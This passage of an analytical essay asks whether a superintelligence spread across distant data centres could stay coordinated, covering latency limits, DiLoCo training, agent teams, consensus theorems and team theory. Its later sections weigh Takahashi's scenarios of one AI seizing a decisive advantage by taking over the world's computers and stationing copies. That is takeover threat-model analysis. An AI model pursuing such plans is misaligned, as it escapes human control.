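3. Each step uses a batch of 4 million tokens, which makes 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens in total. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch barely improves the gradient, so the number of steps has to stay high.
4. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model has about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10³¹ in total.

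The limit is proportional to the square of

(batch size × duration) ÷ (layers × latency)

so halving the latency would allow a run four times as large. About half of the 9 microseconds is the shortest time that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured for a multiplication on one of Nvidia's A100 chips, and the rest allows for the network. Light could travel 2.7 kilometres in that time. They thought engineers might reduce the latency tenfold at most without a very different technology, which would raise the limit a hundredfold.

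Latency was still far from limiting large training runs. A typical multiplication took a chip between 1 and 10 milliseconds, hundreds of times longer than the unavoidable latency. Bandwidth was expected to become a problem sooner, with chips starting to sit idle in runs larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. At the growth rate of the time, 4.2-fold per year, runs would reach that size in about three years.

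Several of their assumptions are now out of date, and the changes favour larger runs. Nvidia's fastest links now join 72 chips, up from eight in the servers they used as a baseline. Li and colleagues report in 2026 that recent models can use batches of tens of millions of tokens. With a batch of 40 million and the same 100 layers, the latency limit would rise from 2 × 10³¹ operations to 2 × 10³³. Cost still puts such a run out of reach, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that even 10³⁰ operations would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

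If chips in two cities shared every layer over 1,000 kilometres of fibre, the 9 microseconds would become 4.8 milliseconds and the limit would fall to about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly less than the largest run in 2024. Data parallelism avoids this because its copies need to exchange data only once per step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites next to gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, is technically feasible. A signal takes 23 milliseconds to travel that far. If each training step takes five seconds, the delay ratio is about 0.005, lower than the ratio of 1 that Sandberg gave the human brain. By this measure, a training run could cover a continent without becoming loosely coupled.

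### Training that seldom synchronises

Bandwidth is a bigger obstacle than latency for training over long distances. At 16 bits per parameter, one update to a 12-billion-parameter model is 192 billion bits, which takes 38 seconds to send over a 5-gigabit-per-second link. If the sites exchanged updates at every step, they would spend most of their time waiting.

DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a method from Google DeepMind, makes these exchanges rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own text for many steps, perhaps 50, and then sends the total change in its parameters. The system averages the changes from all sites, applies the result with some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends every site the new parameters. Between exchanges, each site updates its copy using different information, so the copies drift apart. The sites are therefore loosely coupled by design,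 even though they all work on the same objective.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a recent version that also removes the need for sites to stay synchronized. It divides the parameters into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step, so each fragment is updated across sites only once every 24 steps. Training continues while a fragment is in transit. A central program merges whatever has arrived, and can do so even when only one site has sent its fragment.

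The main reason for this design is that chips fail. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, and in ordinary training each failure delays all the other chips. The Google team trained models with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and simulated failures at that rate. The ordinary method in their comparison could drop failed chips and continue with the rest, and Decoupled DiLoCo used eight separate sites.

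| Method | Simulated failures | Share of chip time doing useful work | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | none | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Ordinary | 1.2 million chips | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.2 million chips | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The differences in scores are small and go in both directions, so loose coupling did little or no harm to these models' performance. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

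Waiting briefly for slower sites still improved the model. In another experiment, the team trained a small model on two generations of chips that ran at different speeds. When the central program waited for all eight sites, the model scored 54.4 on text and 37.6 on vision, but the chips were idle 16% of the time. When it waited for only one site, the chips were never idle, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. The team then let it wait for late sites for up to the length of one step. The scores rose to 55.3 and 37.0, and the chips were still never idle.

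Small differences between sites' copies of a model can also build up. In Reddy's simulation, four sites trained a tiny model over imperfect links, and random errors gave each site a slightly different version of every update. After 40 rounds, the model's error was 0.8% higher than with perfect links. After 640 rounds it was 29% higher, because the copies had drifted apart. Sending every site an exact copy of the parameters only once every ten rounds reduced the increase to about 1%. The model had only 22,000 parameters, so these percentages may not carry over to large models.

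The sites' copies of the model may not need to match exactly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the common average with partial mixing that only keeps the differences between copies small, and its results range from comparable with DiLoCo's to almost the same. However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that averaging after many separate steps combines the sites' learning less well than averaging at every step.

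Nobody has published a test of these methods on the very largest models. Google's comparisons with ordinary training go up to 9 billion parameters, though the gap in quality narrowed as the models grew. Import AI (2025) describes a low-bandwidth method for models of more than 100 billion parameters, when earlier efforts had reached 10 to 30 billion. Training over the ordinary internet, with computers that belong to many different people, is growing about twentyfold per year. Epoch AI considers it technically feasible at the scale of the leading models but expects that its developers won't gather enough computers this decade. (Its spread would also make training harder for governments to monitor.)

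*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the word "distributed" more narrowly, for training across physically distant pools of computers under one central coordinator. Google's runs fit this definition. Such a run ends with every site holding the same model parameters, so loose coupling during training need not produce a group of different minds.

### Teams of copies

A model's owner can run thousands of copies of it as agents (programs that plan, use tools and act over many steps) and have them work on one problem. Each copy reads different material and makes different attempts, so the copies soon hold different information despite having the same parameters.

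*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared such teams with single agents that had the same tools, instructions and total amount of computing. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. In some teams the members worked alone and the system combined their answers. In others they talked to each other directly, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

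The results depended mostly on the task. In financial analysis, where different agents can examine different parts of a company's accounts, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web research, teams whose members talked directly scored 9.2% higher. On a planning game in which each move limits the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks.

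Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to what each agent does not know. A single agent sees its whole history, while a team member sees only its own part and what the others put in their messages. Writing and reading those messages also uses part of a fixed budget. In an earlier study they cite, the agents' pictures of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Mistakes also spread between agents. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams whose agents worked independently multiplied errors 17.2-fold, and teams with a coordinator that checked the work multiplied them 4.4-fold.

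The agents would have had the same trouble on neighbouring chips, because a summary leaves things out however quickly it arrives. The speed of light therefore has little to do with the problem. Better communication between copies depends at least as much on how much they can read and absorb as on how far apart they are.

The equal budgets also make the experiment a stricter test than the argument about superintelligence requires, because it measures whether splitting a fixed amount of computing is efficient. For an owner with spare chips, a team that wastes half its effort may still be worth having if it gets the job done sooner or better. This matters less for the planning game, since extra agents cannot make the next move until the previous one has been chosen. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted explains only about 37% of the variation in performance across all the tasks,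 but it identified the best team structure for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

Adding agents to a team can be inefficient even when the work can be divided among them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in software projects, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams each agent used more, so total token use grew faster than the team did. The best team size probably depends on how the team organises its work, since dozens of agents recently completed a very large mathematical proof together.

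### A very large proof

In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but a computer can check a proof only if every step is spelled out in a formal language. The copies wrote theirs in Lean. Mathematicians had expected the formal proof to take years, but the copies finished it in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about what to do next.

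The agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, using about six billion tokens. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need almost two years to write that many tokens.

In the first, failed attempts, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Peng moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that his group at Columbia University had built with collaborators. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements joined by proofs. Each agent could look up which theorems were still missing, choose one, and search for existing results that might help. The model was the same kind of system before and after the move, so the improvement came largely from how the agents shared information.

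Formal proof suits this arrangement unusually well. An agent using a theorem needs only its statement, which may be a few lines long, not the thousands of lines that prove it. Lean checks every proof automatically, so one agent's mistake cannot spread to the others' work the way mistakes did in Kim and colleagues' teams. Because agents need to exchange so little, they could just as well work on different continents. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to prove a theorem about sums of three primes. The agents communicated only through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

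The agents in the Fermat project followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof, so they knew from the start roughly which intermediate results they needed. Wiles had no existing proof to follow. After a reviewer found a gap in his argument in 1993, he spent a year trying to repair it, partly with a former student, before seeing that an approach he had abandoned earlier would work. Extra copies could have tried more approaches at once during that year, but nobody could have assigned them the remaining lemmas before knowing which approach would work.

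## What distant parts can agree on, and how fast

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could easily keep their shared record correct, because a theorem stayed proved once Lean had accepted it. Most shared information is harder to keep correct. Suppose a system records its bank balance at two sites, and both copies show $100. If each site spends $80 before it receives an update from the other, the system overspends by $60.

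Copies are consistent, in the strict sense used here, if everyone who reads them gets the answers that a single up-to-date copy would give. The sites therefore have to agree on which changes happened and in what order. Over long distances, there may be no true order. Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, give the example of two messages posted 10 milliseconds apart in London and Singapore. Light takes about 32 milliseconds to travel between the two cities, so by special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which message came first. The sites have to choose an order, for example by sorting messages by the sender's clock time, as Google's worldwide database Spanner does.

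### The coordinated attack

Adopting anything jointly is harder than it looks if messages can get lost. The standard illustration is the two generals puzzle, which Halpern and Moses analysed in detail in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may be captured on the way. Neither general will attack unless certain that the other will too.

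General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack yet. B sends back a confirmation, and that arrives too. Now A knows that B has the plan, but B does not know whether the confirmation arrived. If it did not, A will stay in camp, so B will not attack either. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A would not know whether that message arrived.

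No number of messages is enough. Suppose some procedure did work, and consider the attack it produces after the fewest deliveries. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrives, so he would attack even if it were lost. Since the two always attack together, the other general would have to attack too. The attack would then need one delivery fewer, which contradicts the assumption that we started with the fewest. The contradiction is avoided only if the attack needs no deliveries, but then B has never heard of the plan.

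The generals lack common knowledge, which requires that everyone know the plan, know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. These higher levels can matter in practice. In another puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each has realised that the other would have said yes the first time on seeing a clean forehead. Without the announcement, neither could ever have worked out that they were muddy, however often he asked.

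Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge, and that unreliable messages can never create it. A fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become so even if no messages had been delivered. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. The result also holds when every message is certain to arrive but there is no limit on how long it may take.

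Even a short, known limit on the delay does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a message arrives either at once or after exactly one second. The sender must wait a second to be sure the receiver has it. The receiver cannot tell which delay occurred, so it does not know when the sender's wait will end. Each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes another second, and common knowledge needs infinitely many levels. If the message always took exactly one second, it would be common knowledge one second after it was sent. The obstacle is uncertainty about the delay, since a long delay of known length only adds waiting time.

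Timing in real systems is always somewhat uncertain, so strictly speaking these systems never gain common knowledge of anything new. People don't either, even in the same room, because they don't all take in an announcement at the same instant. Halpern and Moses therefore defined weaker forms of common knowledge that real systems can reach.

| Weaker form | What the parts can rely on | What it takes |
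|---|---|---|
| Within an interval | All parts learn the fact within, say, a millisecond of each other | Messages that reach everyone within a known window |
| Eventual | Every part learns the fact sooner or later | Messages that always arrive, however late |
| Timestamped | Every part knows the fact when its own clock shows a set time | A limit on delay, and clocks that stay close together |

Timestamps help the sites of a system spread over a continent act at nearly the same time. Suppose messages always arrive within 100 milliseconds and all clocks agree to within a microsecond. One site can send the instruction "start at noon" a second before noon, and every site will start within a microsecond of the others. Sites farther apart may need more notice, but they can start just as closely together if their clocks agree equally well.

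If messages can get lost, no protocol can guarantee even that general B will eventually follow general A. But a high probability is easy to get. If each messenger has an independent 90% chance of getting through, A can send six and attack at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. A then attacks alone about one time in a million. Most designers would accept that risk, since an earthquake or a software fault is more likely to ruin the plan.

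### When one part may have stopped

Parts can fail, and so can the messages between them. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) studied consensus, in which all the working computers in a group must settle on the same value, such as yes or no. They assumed that every message arrives intact but delays have no upper limit, that the computers have no synchronised clocks, and that one computer may stop without warning. Under these conditions, no deterministic method (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee that the group ever decides. Computer scientists call this the FLP theorem, after the three authors' initials.

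The other computers can't tell a stopped computer from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, it may have been working all along and have reached a different decision.

The proof calls a situation open if the group could still end up with either answer, depending on the order in which messages arrive. It has two parts:

1. Some starting situation is open. Suppose instead that the computers' initial votes always fixed the result. Changing the votes one at a time would lead from a start that ends in "no" to one that ends in "yes", so at some point a single computer's vote would make the difference. But that computer might stop before it sends anything. The others could not then tell the two starts apart, so they would have to give the same answer in both.
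2. An open situation can stay open while every message still gets delivered. If it could not, there would be a moment at which delivering one message before another fixed the answer as "yes" and the reverse order fixed it as "no". If the two messages went to different computers, the order would make no difference. If they went to the same computer, it might stop just afterwards, and the rest would have to decide without knowing which message came first.

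An unlucky order of deliveries can therefore keep the group undecided forever. Gilbert and Lynch (2012) point out in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that the possibility of a failure is enough for this to happen, even if no computer actually fails. In *Effectively Nonblocking Consensus Procedures Can Execute Forever*, Constable (2011) gave a version of the proof that constructs the endless run step by step, so in principle somebody could build an attacker that prevents a decision by choosing the order of deliveries.

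The theorem that Fischer and colleagues proved applies to one model of a system and, as *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) stresses, is not a universal physical law. Fischer and colleagues did not think it showed that consensus is impossible in practice. Engineers get round it by dropping one of its assumptions. Some methods let the computers make random choices. With these methods, an unlucky run can still go on for a long time, but the probability that it never ends is zero.

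A more common approach is to assume that messages will be prompt at least sometimes. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, describes a method of this kind that she published with Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer in 1988. A coordinator asks the computers to lock in a proposed value, and the value becomes final once a majority has done so. If the attempt stalls, another coordinator tries, but it must first consult a majority. Any two majorities share at least one member, so the new coordinator learns of any value that may already be final. The group may decide nothing while messages are slow, but it never makes conflicting decisions. Paxos, a widely used method, follows the same idea.

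This method works only if fewer than half of the computers stop. Gilbert and Lynch report that tolerating *f* stopped computers takes *f* + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case if delays have a known limit, and *f* + 2 rounds of prompt messages if messages are only sometimes prompt. For five sites with a one-way delay of 20 milliseconds, two of which may stop, that is 60 milliseconds in the first case and 80 in the second.

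Good clocks help because they let a computer set a deadline and treat a missing message as a failure. Lynch and Jennifer Lundelius showed that if the delay between two sites varies by a millisecond, the sites can't be sure of matching their clocks to better than half a millisecond by exchanging messages alone. Satellite navigation signals can do far better, in principle to below a nanosecond. But *Time is not a Healer, but it Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* (2023) cites a 1989 proof that deterministic consensus is impossible even with perfectly timed rounds if, in each round, one computer may fail to send some of its messages.

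Some tasks need only approximate agreement. Even with unlimited delays, sites can bring their estimates of a price or a temperature close together by repeatedly discarding the most extreme estimates and averaging the rest. If each round halves the spread, ten rounds make it about a thousand times smaller. This method does not help with a yes-or-no choice.

### Parts that send false messages

A broken or hijacked part may keep sending wrong messages, and may tell different parts different things. Research on this problem began with aircraft altimeters, one of which might give bad readings. A system can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of its parts are faulty in this way.

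An example with three sites shows why. Site A must tell B and C whether to go ahead, and B and C then compare what they heard. In one case, A is honest and says "go" to both, but C lies and claims that A said "stop". B should go, because an honest A said so. In another case, A is the liar and says "go" to B and "stop" to C, and C truthfully reports "stop". B receives the same messages as before, so it goes. C heard "stop" from A and "go" from B, so by the same reasoning it stops, and the two honest sites have done opposite things. Extra rounds of messages do not help, because the liar can keep sending messages that fit its lie.

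Digital signatures prevent this trick, since C can no longer invent a message from A. But if delays have no known limit, the threshold of a third applies even to signed messages. With *n* sites and *f* liars, a site can't safely wait for more than *n* − *f* answers, because the liars may stay silent. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members. At least one shared member must be honest to rule out conflicting decisions, so *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*. With ten sites and three liars, any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one is honest. With nine sites, two groups of six may share only the three liars.

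Lynch and colleagues found that the same threshold applies to synchronising clocks and to approximate agreement. The threshold offers an AI system less protection than it appears to if all the parts run copies of one model, because a single flaw or successful attack could affect every copy at once, however many there are.

### When the network splits

The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Gilbert and Lynch proved in 2002, deals with copies of data that users read and change. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A system is available if every request gets an answer. A partition is a failure that splits the network into groups that cannot communicate. During a partition, a system has to give up either consistency or availability.

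To prove this, suppose a broken cable separates two sites. A user at the first site changes the shared balance to either $20 or $90, and then another user asks for the balance at the second site. The second site has received no update, so it has the same information in both cases. Any answer it gives may be wrong, and if it waits for the cable to be repaired, the user gets no answer until then.

Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, objected that the theorem's formal version has little to do with speed. An answer that arrives after a week still counts as available. If every break in the network ends eventually, a system can wait for repairs, answer correctly, and be both consistent and available. The proof therefore works only if a break can last forever. Kleppmann suggested asking how much longer each operation takes when messages slow down, which is closer to what users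 notice. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) notes that strictly consistent systems respond slowly over wide areas even when the network is healthy.

Lee and colleagues turned the trade-off into a formula. Leaving out the time a site spends on its own earlier work, it comes to

least wait for an answer = latency − permitted staleness

where staleness is how far out of date an answer may be, and the latency includes processing time and clock errors. The wait cannot be less than zero. If the latency becomes infinite, either the wait or the staleness has to become infinite too, which is the CAP theorem. For shorter delays, the formula gives a designer a continuous range of choices.

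### Two sites 4,000 kilometres apart

A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to cross 4,000 kilometres of fibre, so a message and its reply between two sites that far apart take about 40 milliseconds. A processor that takes a step every nanosecond completes 4 × 10⁷ steps in that time. The system's designer has three main ways to handle decisions the sites share.

Waiting for a distant site makes sense before actions that nobody can undo. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a strictly up-to-date answer may take 20 milliseconds. The wait falls to 5 milliseconds if an answer 15 milliseconds old is acceptable, and to zero if one 20 milliseconds old is. A decision that needs a full exchange takes 40 milliseconds, so the two sites can make at most 25 decisions per second if each depends on the last, but they can settle thousands of unrelated decisions in the same exchange.

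Adding sites can shorten the wait. If three of five sites are close together, they form a majority that can agree within a millisecond or so. The decision reaches the distant sites 20 milliseconds later. Users near the distant sites still have to wait for an exchange with the majority, so this arrangement works best if most of the urgent decisions arise near the three close sites.

Instead of waiting for a distant site to reply, a system can act on a guess and repair any mistake later. A cash machine that loses contact with the bank may still pay out up to a fixed limit, perhaps $200. If the account turns out to be empty, the bank charges the customer and asks for the money back. The bank accepts this small loss because a machine that refuses to pay loses business. A computer can also guess the other site's reply and continue working from that guess. If the guess is right nine times out of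 ten, and a wrong one wastes the 40 milliseconds spent waiting for the reply, the average loss is 4 milliseconds. But the computer has to hold back any irreversible action until the real reply arrives.

Some work never needs repair. According to *Complete CALM* (2026), a task avoids the CAP trade-off exactly when it is monotonic, which means roughly that new information can add to earlier results but never overturn them. The Fermat project's list of proved theorems meets this condition, because two copies can be merged in any order. The claim "nobody is working on this theorem yet" fails it, since a message already on its way may make the claim false. Designers can sometimes make a task fit the condition by accepting a small flaw. Amazon's shopping basket was built to combine all the items from conflicting copies, so no added item is lost, although a deleted one may reappear.

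The two sites could split authority in advance by dividing their $100 and letting each spend up to $50 without asking. They can never overspend, and neither has to wait. But a site may have to refuse a $70 purchase that the system as a whole could afford, unless it takes 40 milliseconds to ask the other site for part of its allowance. The division works well only if somebody predicted where the money would be needed.

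A system can combine these methods. Gilbert and Lynch observe that large services often consist of subsystems with different trade-offs. A superintelligence could wait for agreement before changing its goals or its own design, split its budget in advance, and, for everything else, let each site repair its own mistakes. It would then use most of its 4 × 10⁷ steps per exchange for useful work.

### Takahashi's argument

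Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, first published in Japanese in 2018, used the FLP and CAP theorems to ask whether one AI could come to dominate all others. The paper describes four long-term scenarios:

- In the singleton scenario, one agent gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents.
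- In the multipolar scenario, such an advantage is technically possible, but treaties or other outside factors keep any agent from reaching it.
- In the ecosystem scenario, agents run into limits before any of them gets that far. Many agents depend on each other and on people, and nobody can switch the whole network off.
- In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions.

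Six constraints determine which scenario comes about. Four concern a single agent: its autonomy, its ability to improve its own structure, its energy efficiency, and the time it needs to develop better hardware. The other two are relative advantage and locality, and together they make up an argument about distribution:

1. To stay ahead of its rivals, an agent has to predict what they will do before they do it, after allowing for its own communication delays.
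2. The computing that many prediction problems need grows very quickly with their size. Extra computing therefore brings only logarithmic gains, and a secure lead takes orders of magnitude more computing than anyone else has.
3. The speed of light limits how much computing an agent can draw on within a given response time.
4. The agent could station copies of itself in distant places beforehand. But to make decisions from the same information the copies have to replicate it, and the CAP and FLP theorems imply an upper limit on the response speed that such a group can guarantee.
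5. So making more copies cannot extend an agent's advantage indefinitely.

Takahashi concluded that an agent trying to become a singleton by taking over most of the world's computers would have to overcome both constraints, which is only possible under many stringent conditions. It might do better by rapidly improving its own hardware. Luck could also help, if an agent with a temporary lead made it permanent before the others caught up. The paper looks for where the scenarios diverge and doesn't predict which will happen. It treats the speed of light as a much firmer barrier than energy, because reversible computing might get around the Landauer limit.

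### How well the argument holds up

The fourth step infers a limit on speed from the two theorems, but neither contains one. FLP concerns whether a group is certain to decide at all, and formal availability under CAP sets no deadline. Takahashi concedes that a system can often avoid both difficulties by waiting long enough for failures to be repaired. Random choices, deadlines and good clocks remove much of the remaining difficulty. Distance does limit response speed, and Lee and colleagues' formula describes that limit better than the theorems do. No method can complete a round trip between sites 4,000 kilometres apart in less than the 27 milliseconds that light would need in a vacuum.

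The worst case deserves more attention in a conflict than in ordinary business. Cloud companies rarely face an opponent who deliberately delays their messages in the most harmful order, as Constable's attacker would, but a hostile AI might try to. Random choices are a good defence against such delays, because the attacker cannot plan around a coin toss that has not happened yet. They don't help if a rival cuts the cables, and the separated parts would then face the choice that the CAP theorem describes.

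Takahashi's second step may also prove less than it seems to. Suppose an agent has ten options at each move and tries to examine every line of play. A thousand times more computing lets it look only three moves further ahead, which is a logarithmic gain. But in a game like chess, looking a few moves further ahead can decide the result. And an agent may not need better predictions if it has more factories, more money or better weapons than its rivals.

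How much the delays matter depends on how fast the contest is. In automated trading or cyberattacks, 40 milliseconds can be a long time. In a slower contest, such as building power stations or designing new chips, two sites 4,000 kilometres apart can complete about 65 million exchanges per month, so the delay will hardly harm their decisions. Extra copies are also useful for work that needs no common decision, such as searching for a drug or a software flaw.

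An agent spread over 4,000 kilometres faces the same delays as a rival spread over the same distance. A compact rival has an advantage near home, where it can respond to an event before news of it reaches a distant opponent. This helps defenders in very fast contests. But any copy that the larger agent has already stationed nearby has the same advantage, and an agent with enough resources could put more computing near each rival than the rival has itself.

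Light-speed delay therefore gives some support to the ecosystem scenario in contests that last milliseconds, but very little in contests that last months. It is a stronger constraint on how centralised a dominant agent could be than on whether one could exist. An agent would be easy to outpace if it needed a single up-to-date picture of the world before every action. It could avoid this weakness if it could rely on its distant copies to act well without consulting each other.

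## How parts that share a goal should act apart

Distant copies can act well without consulting each other if they or their designer chose good rules beforehand. The economist Jacob Marschak began studying such rules in the 1950s, and he and Roy Radner developed the subject into team theory. The members of a team have different information but share a single payoff, which they all want to maximise. According to *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023), the basic difference from an ordinary centralised decision is that the members cannot share what they know.

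In the simplest version of the problem, the state of the world is random and each part observes some of it. Each part has a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. A solution is a set of these rules, one for each part, and the best solution has the highest expected payoff.

Moving a system's hardware apart makes its parts a team, with a shared goal but different information. Suppose the owner of a system moves half of its chips to a site 4,000 kilometres away. Each half now gets some information late, but both still rank outcomes in the same way. Neither can gain by bluffing, threatening or keeping secrets, because whatever hurts one hurts the other. Extra information never lowers the best payoff a team can achieve, since the parts can ignore it. Between rivals, information can do harm. If a seller discovers the most a buyer would pay, for example, the buyer will probably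 end up paying it. Making the two halves rivals would take something more than delay, such as a difference in their goals.

### When no part can improve alone

Even a team with no conflict of interest can settle on bad rules. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives an example in which two parts each choose *a* or *b*. The team gets 2 if both choose *a* and 6 if both choose *b*, but loses 10 if they differ.

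If both choose *a*, neither can improve the result by switching alone. A set of rules with this property is called person-by-person optimal. The best joint rule always has the property, but so do some worse ones, including this one, since the team could get 6.

A team can easily end up with the worse rule if it improves one part's rule at a time. Suppose part 2 currently chooses *a* with probability *p*. Part 1's expected payoff is 12*p* − 10 for *a* and 6 − 16*p* for *b*, so *a* is the better choice whenever *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. If *p* starts above that threshold, both parts soon choose *a* every time. Sinha and colleagues reduce this problem by giving high payoffs extra weight early in the search and gradually removing that extra weight. In their example, the team reaches the payoff of 6 even when both parts start by choosing *a* 90% of the time.

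Radner found a condition under which a team cannot get stuck in this way. As *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) states it, the cost must be convex and differentiable in the parts' actions, and some technical requirements must also hold. Convex means that the point halfway between two sets of actions never has a higher cost than the average of the two. Differentiable means that the cost has no kinks. Under these conditions, if no small change to any one part's rule lowers the expected cost, the rules are the best joint rules.

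The choice between *a* and *b* fails the condition because there is nothing halfway between them. A kink in the penalty for errors can also leave a team stuck. Suppose two people want to raise a table by a metre, and the penalty is 1 for each metre an end falls short and 3 for each metre of difference in height between the ends. If one person lifts an end by 10 centimetres, the penalty for shortfall drops by 0.1 but the penalty for tilt rises by 0.3, so neither person gains by lifting first. If the tilt penalty were instead 3 times the square of the difference, the same lift would add only 0.03, and either person could reduce the total by starting alone. Radner's condition suits decisions about amounts, such as how much power each site should draw, better than yes-or-no choices.

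### Two parts and two bits

A small game shows how much a team can lose when its parts can't communicate. Each of two parts receives a private random bit, 0 or 1, and chooses a bit of its own without hearing from the other. If both inputs are 1, the team wins when the choices differ; otherwise, it wins when they match. Physicists call this the CHSH game, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who discovered the inequality behind it.

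Let part A choose *a*₀ when its input is 0 and *a*₁ when its input is 1, and let part B choose *b*₀ or *b*₁ in the same way. To win every time, they would need

*a*₀ = *b*₀, *a*₀ = *b*₁, *a*₁ = *b*₀ and *a*₁ ≠ *b*₁

The three equalities make all four bits the same, which contradicts *a*₁ ≠ *b*₁. So the parts can win in at most three of the four equally likely cases, or 75% of the time, and they achieve this if both always choose 0. A shared list of random numbers does not help, because for each number the parts still follow some pair of fixed rules, and no such pair wins more than 75% of the time.

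They can do better if each part holds one of two entangled particles. Somebody prepares these particles together, so that measurements on them later give linked results. Each part measures its particle at an angle that depends on its input, and uses the result, 0 or 1, as its choice. For a suitable pair of particles, the results agree with probability cos²δ, where δ is the difference between the two angles. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* gives angles that achieve the best possible result:

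| Inputs (A, B) | A's angle | B's angle | Difference | Results agree | Team wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 0, 1 | 0° | −22.5° | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 1, 0 | 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 1, 1 | 45° | −22.5° | 67.5° | 14.6% | 85.4% |

The particles improve coordination without sending any signal. Whatever angle A uses, B's result is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so B learns nothing about A's input. The link appears only when somebody compares the two sets of results. The 85% limit comes from quantum mechanics, not from the ban on faster-than-light signals. *Test to separate quantum theory from non-signaling theories* (2017) describes an imaginary device, forbidden by quantum mechanics, that would win every time without sending a signal.

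The parts can win every time if A can send B a single bit. A sends its input and chooses 0, and B chooses 1 only if both inputs are 1.

Ding and Jiang (2024), in *Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy*, proposed using entanglement for decisions that cannot wait for a message, such as high-frequency trades. Ding and Xu (2026), in *Quantum Telepathy*, give the example of the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ. Light takes 188 microseconds to travel the 56.3 kilometres between their data centres, while a trading program can act within one microsecond. Li, Kikura and colleagues (2026), in *Operational criteria for quantum advantage in latency-constrained nonlocal games*, designed hardware that would support about 8,000 such decisions per second over 50 kilometres of fibre. They point out that the advantage has to show before the market changes. With perfect entanglement, the team would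 need about 160 rounds, or 20 milliseconds, to score on average three standard deviations above the 75% limit. Noise that weakens the link by more than about 29% removes the advantage.

Parts without entanglement can also gain by planning many rounds together. Suppose ten pairs of inputs arrive at once and the team has to win all ten rounds. If the parts treat each round separately, they succeed 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of the time. *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (Ambainis, 2026) proves that no strategy without entanglement can beat a rate of 0.809 per round, or 12% for ten rounds. Earlier work had found strategies that approach this rate in long batches. Entangled parts can reach 0.854 per round, or about 21% for ten.

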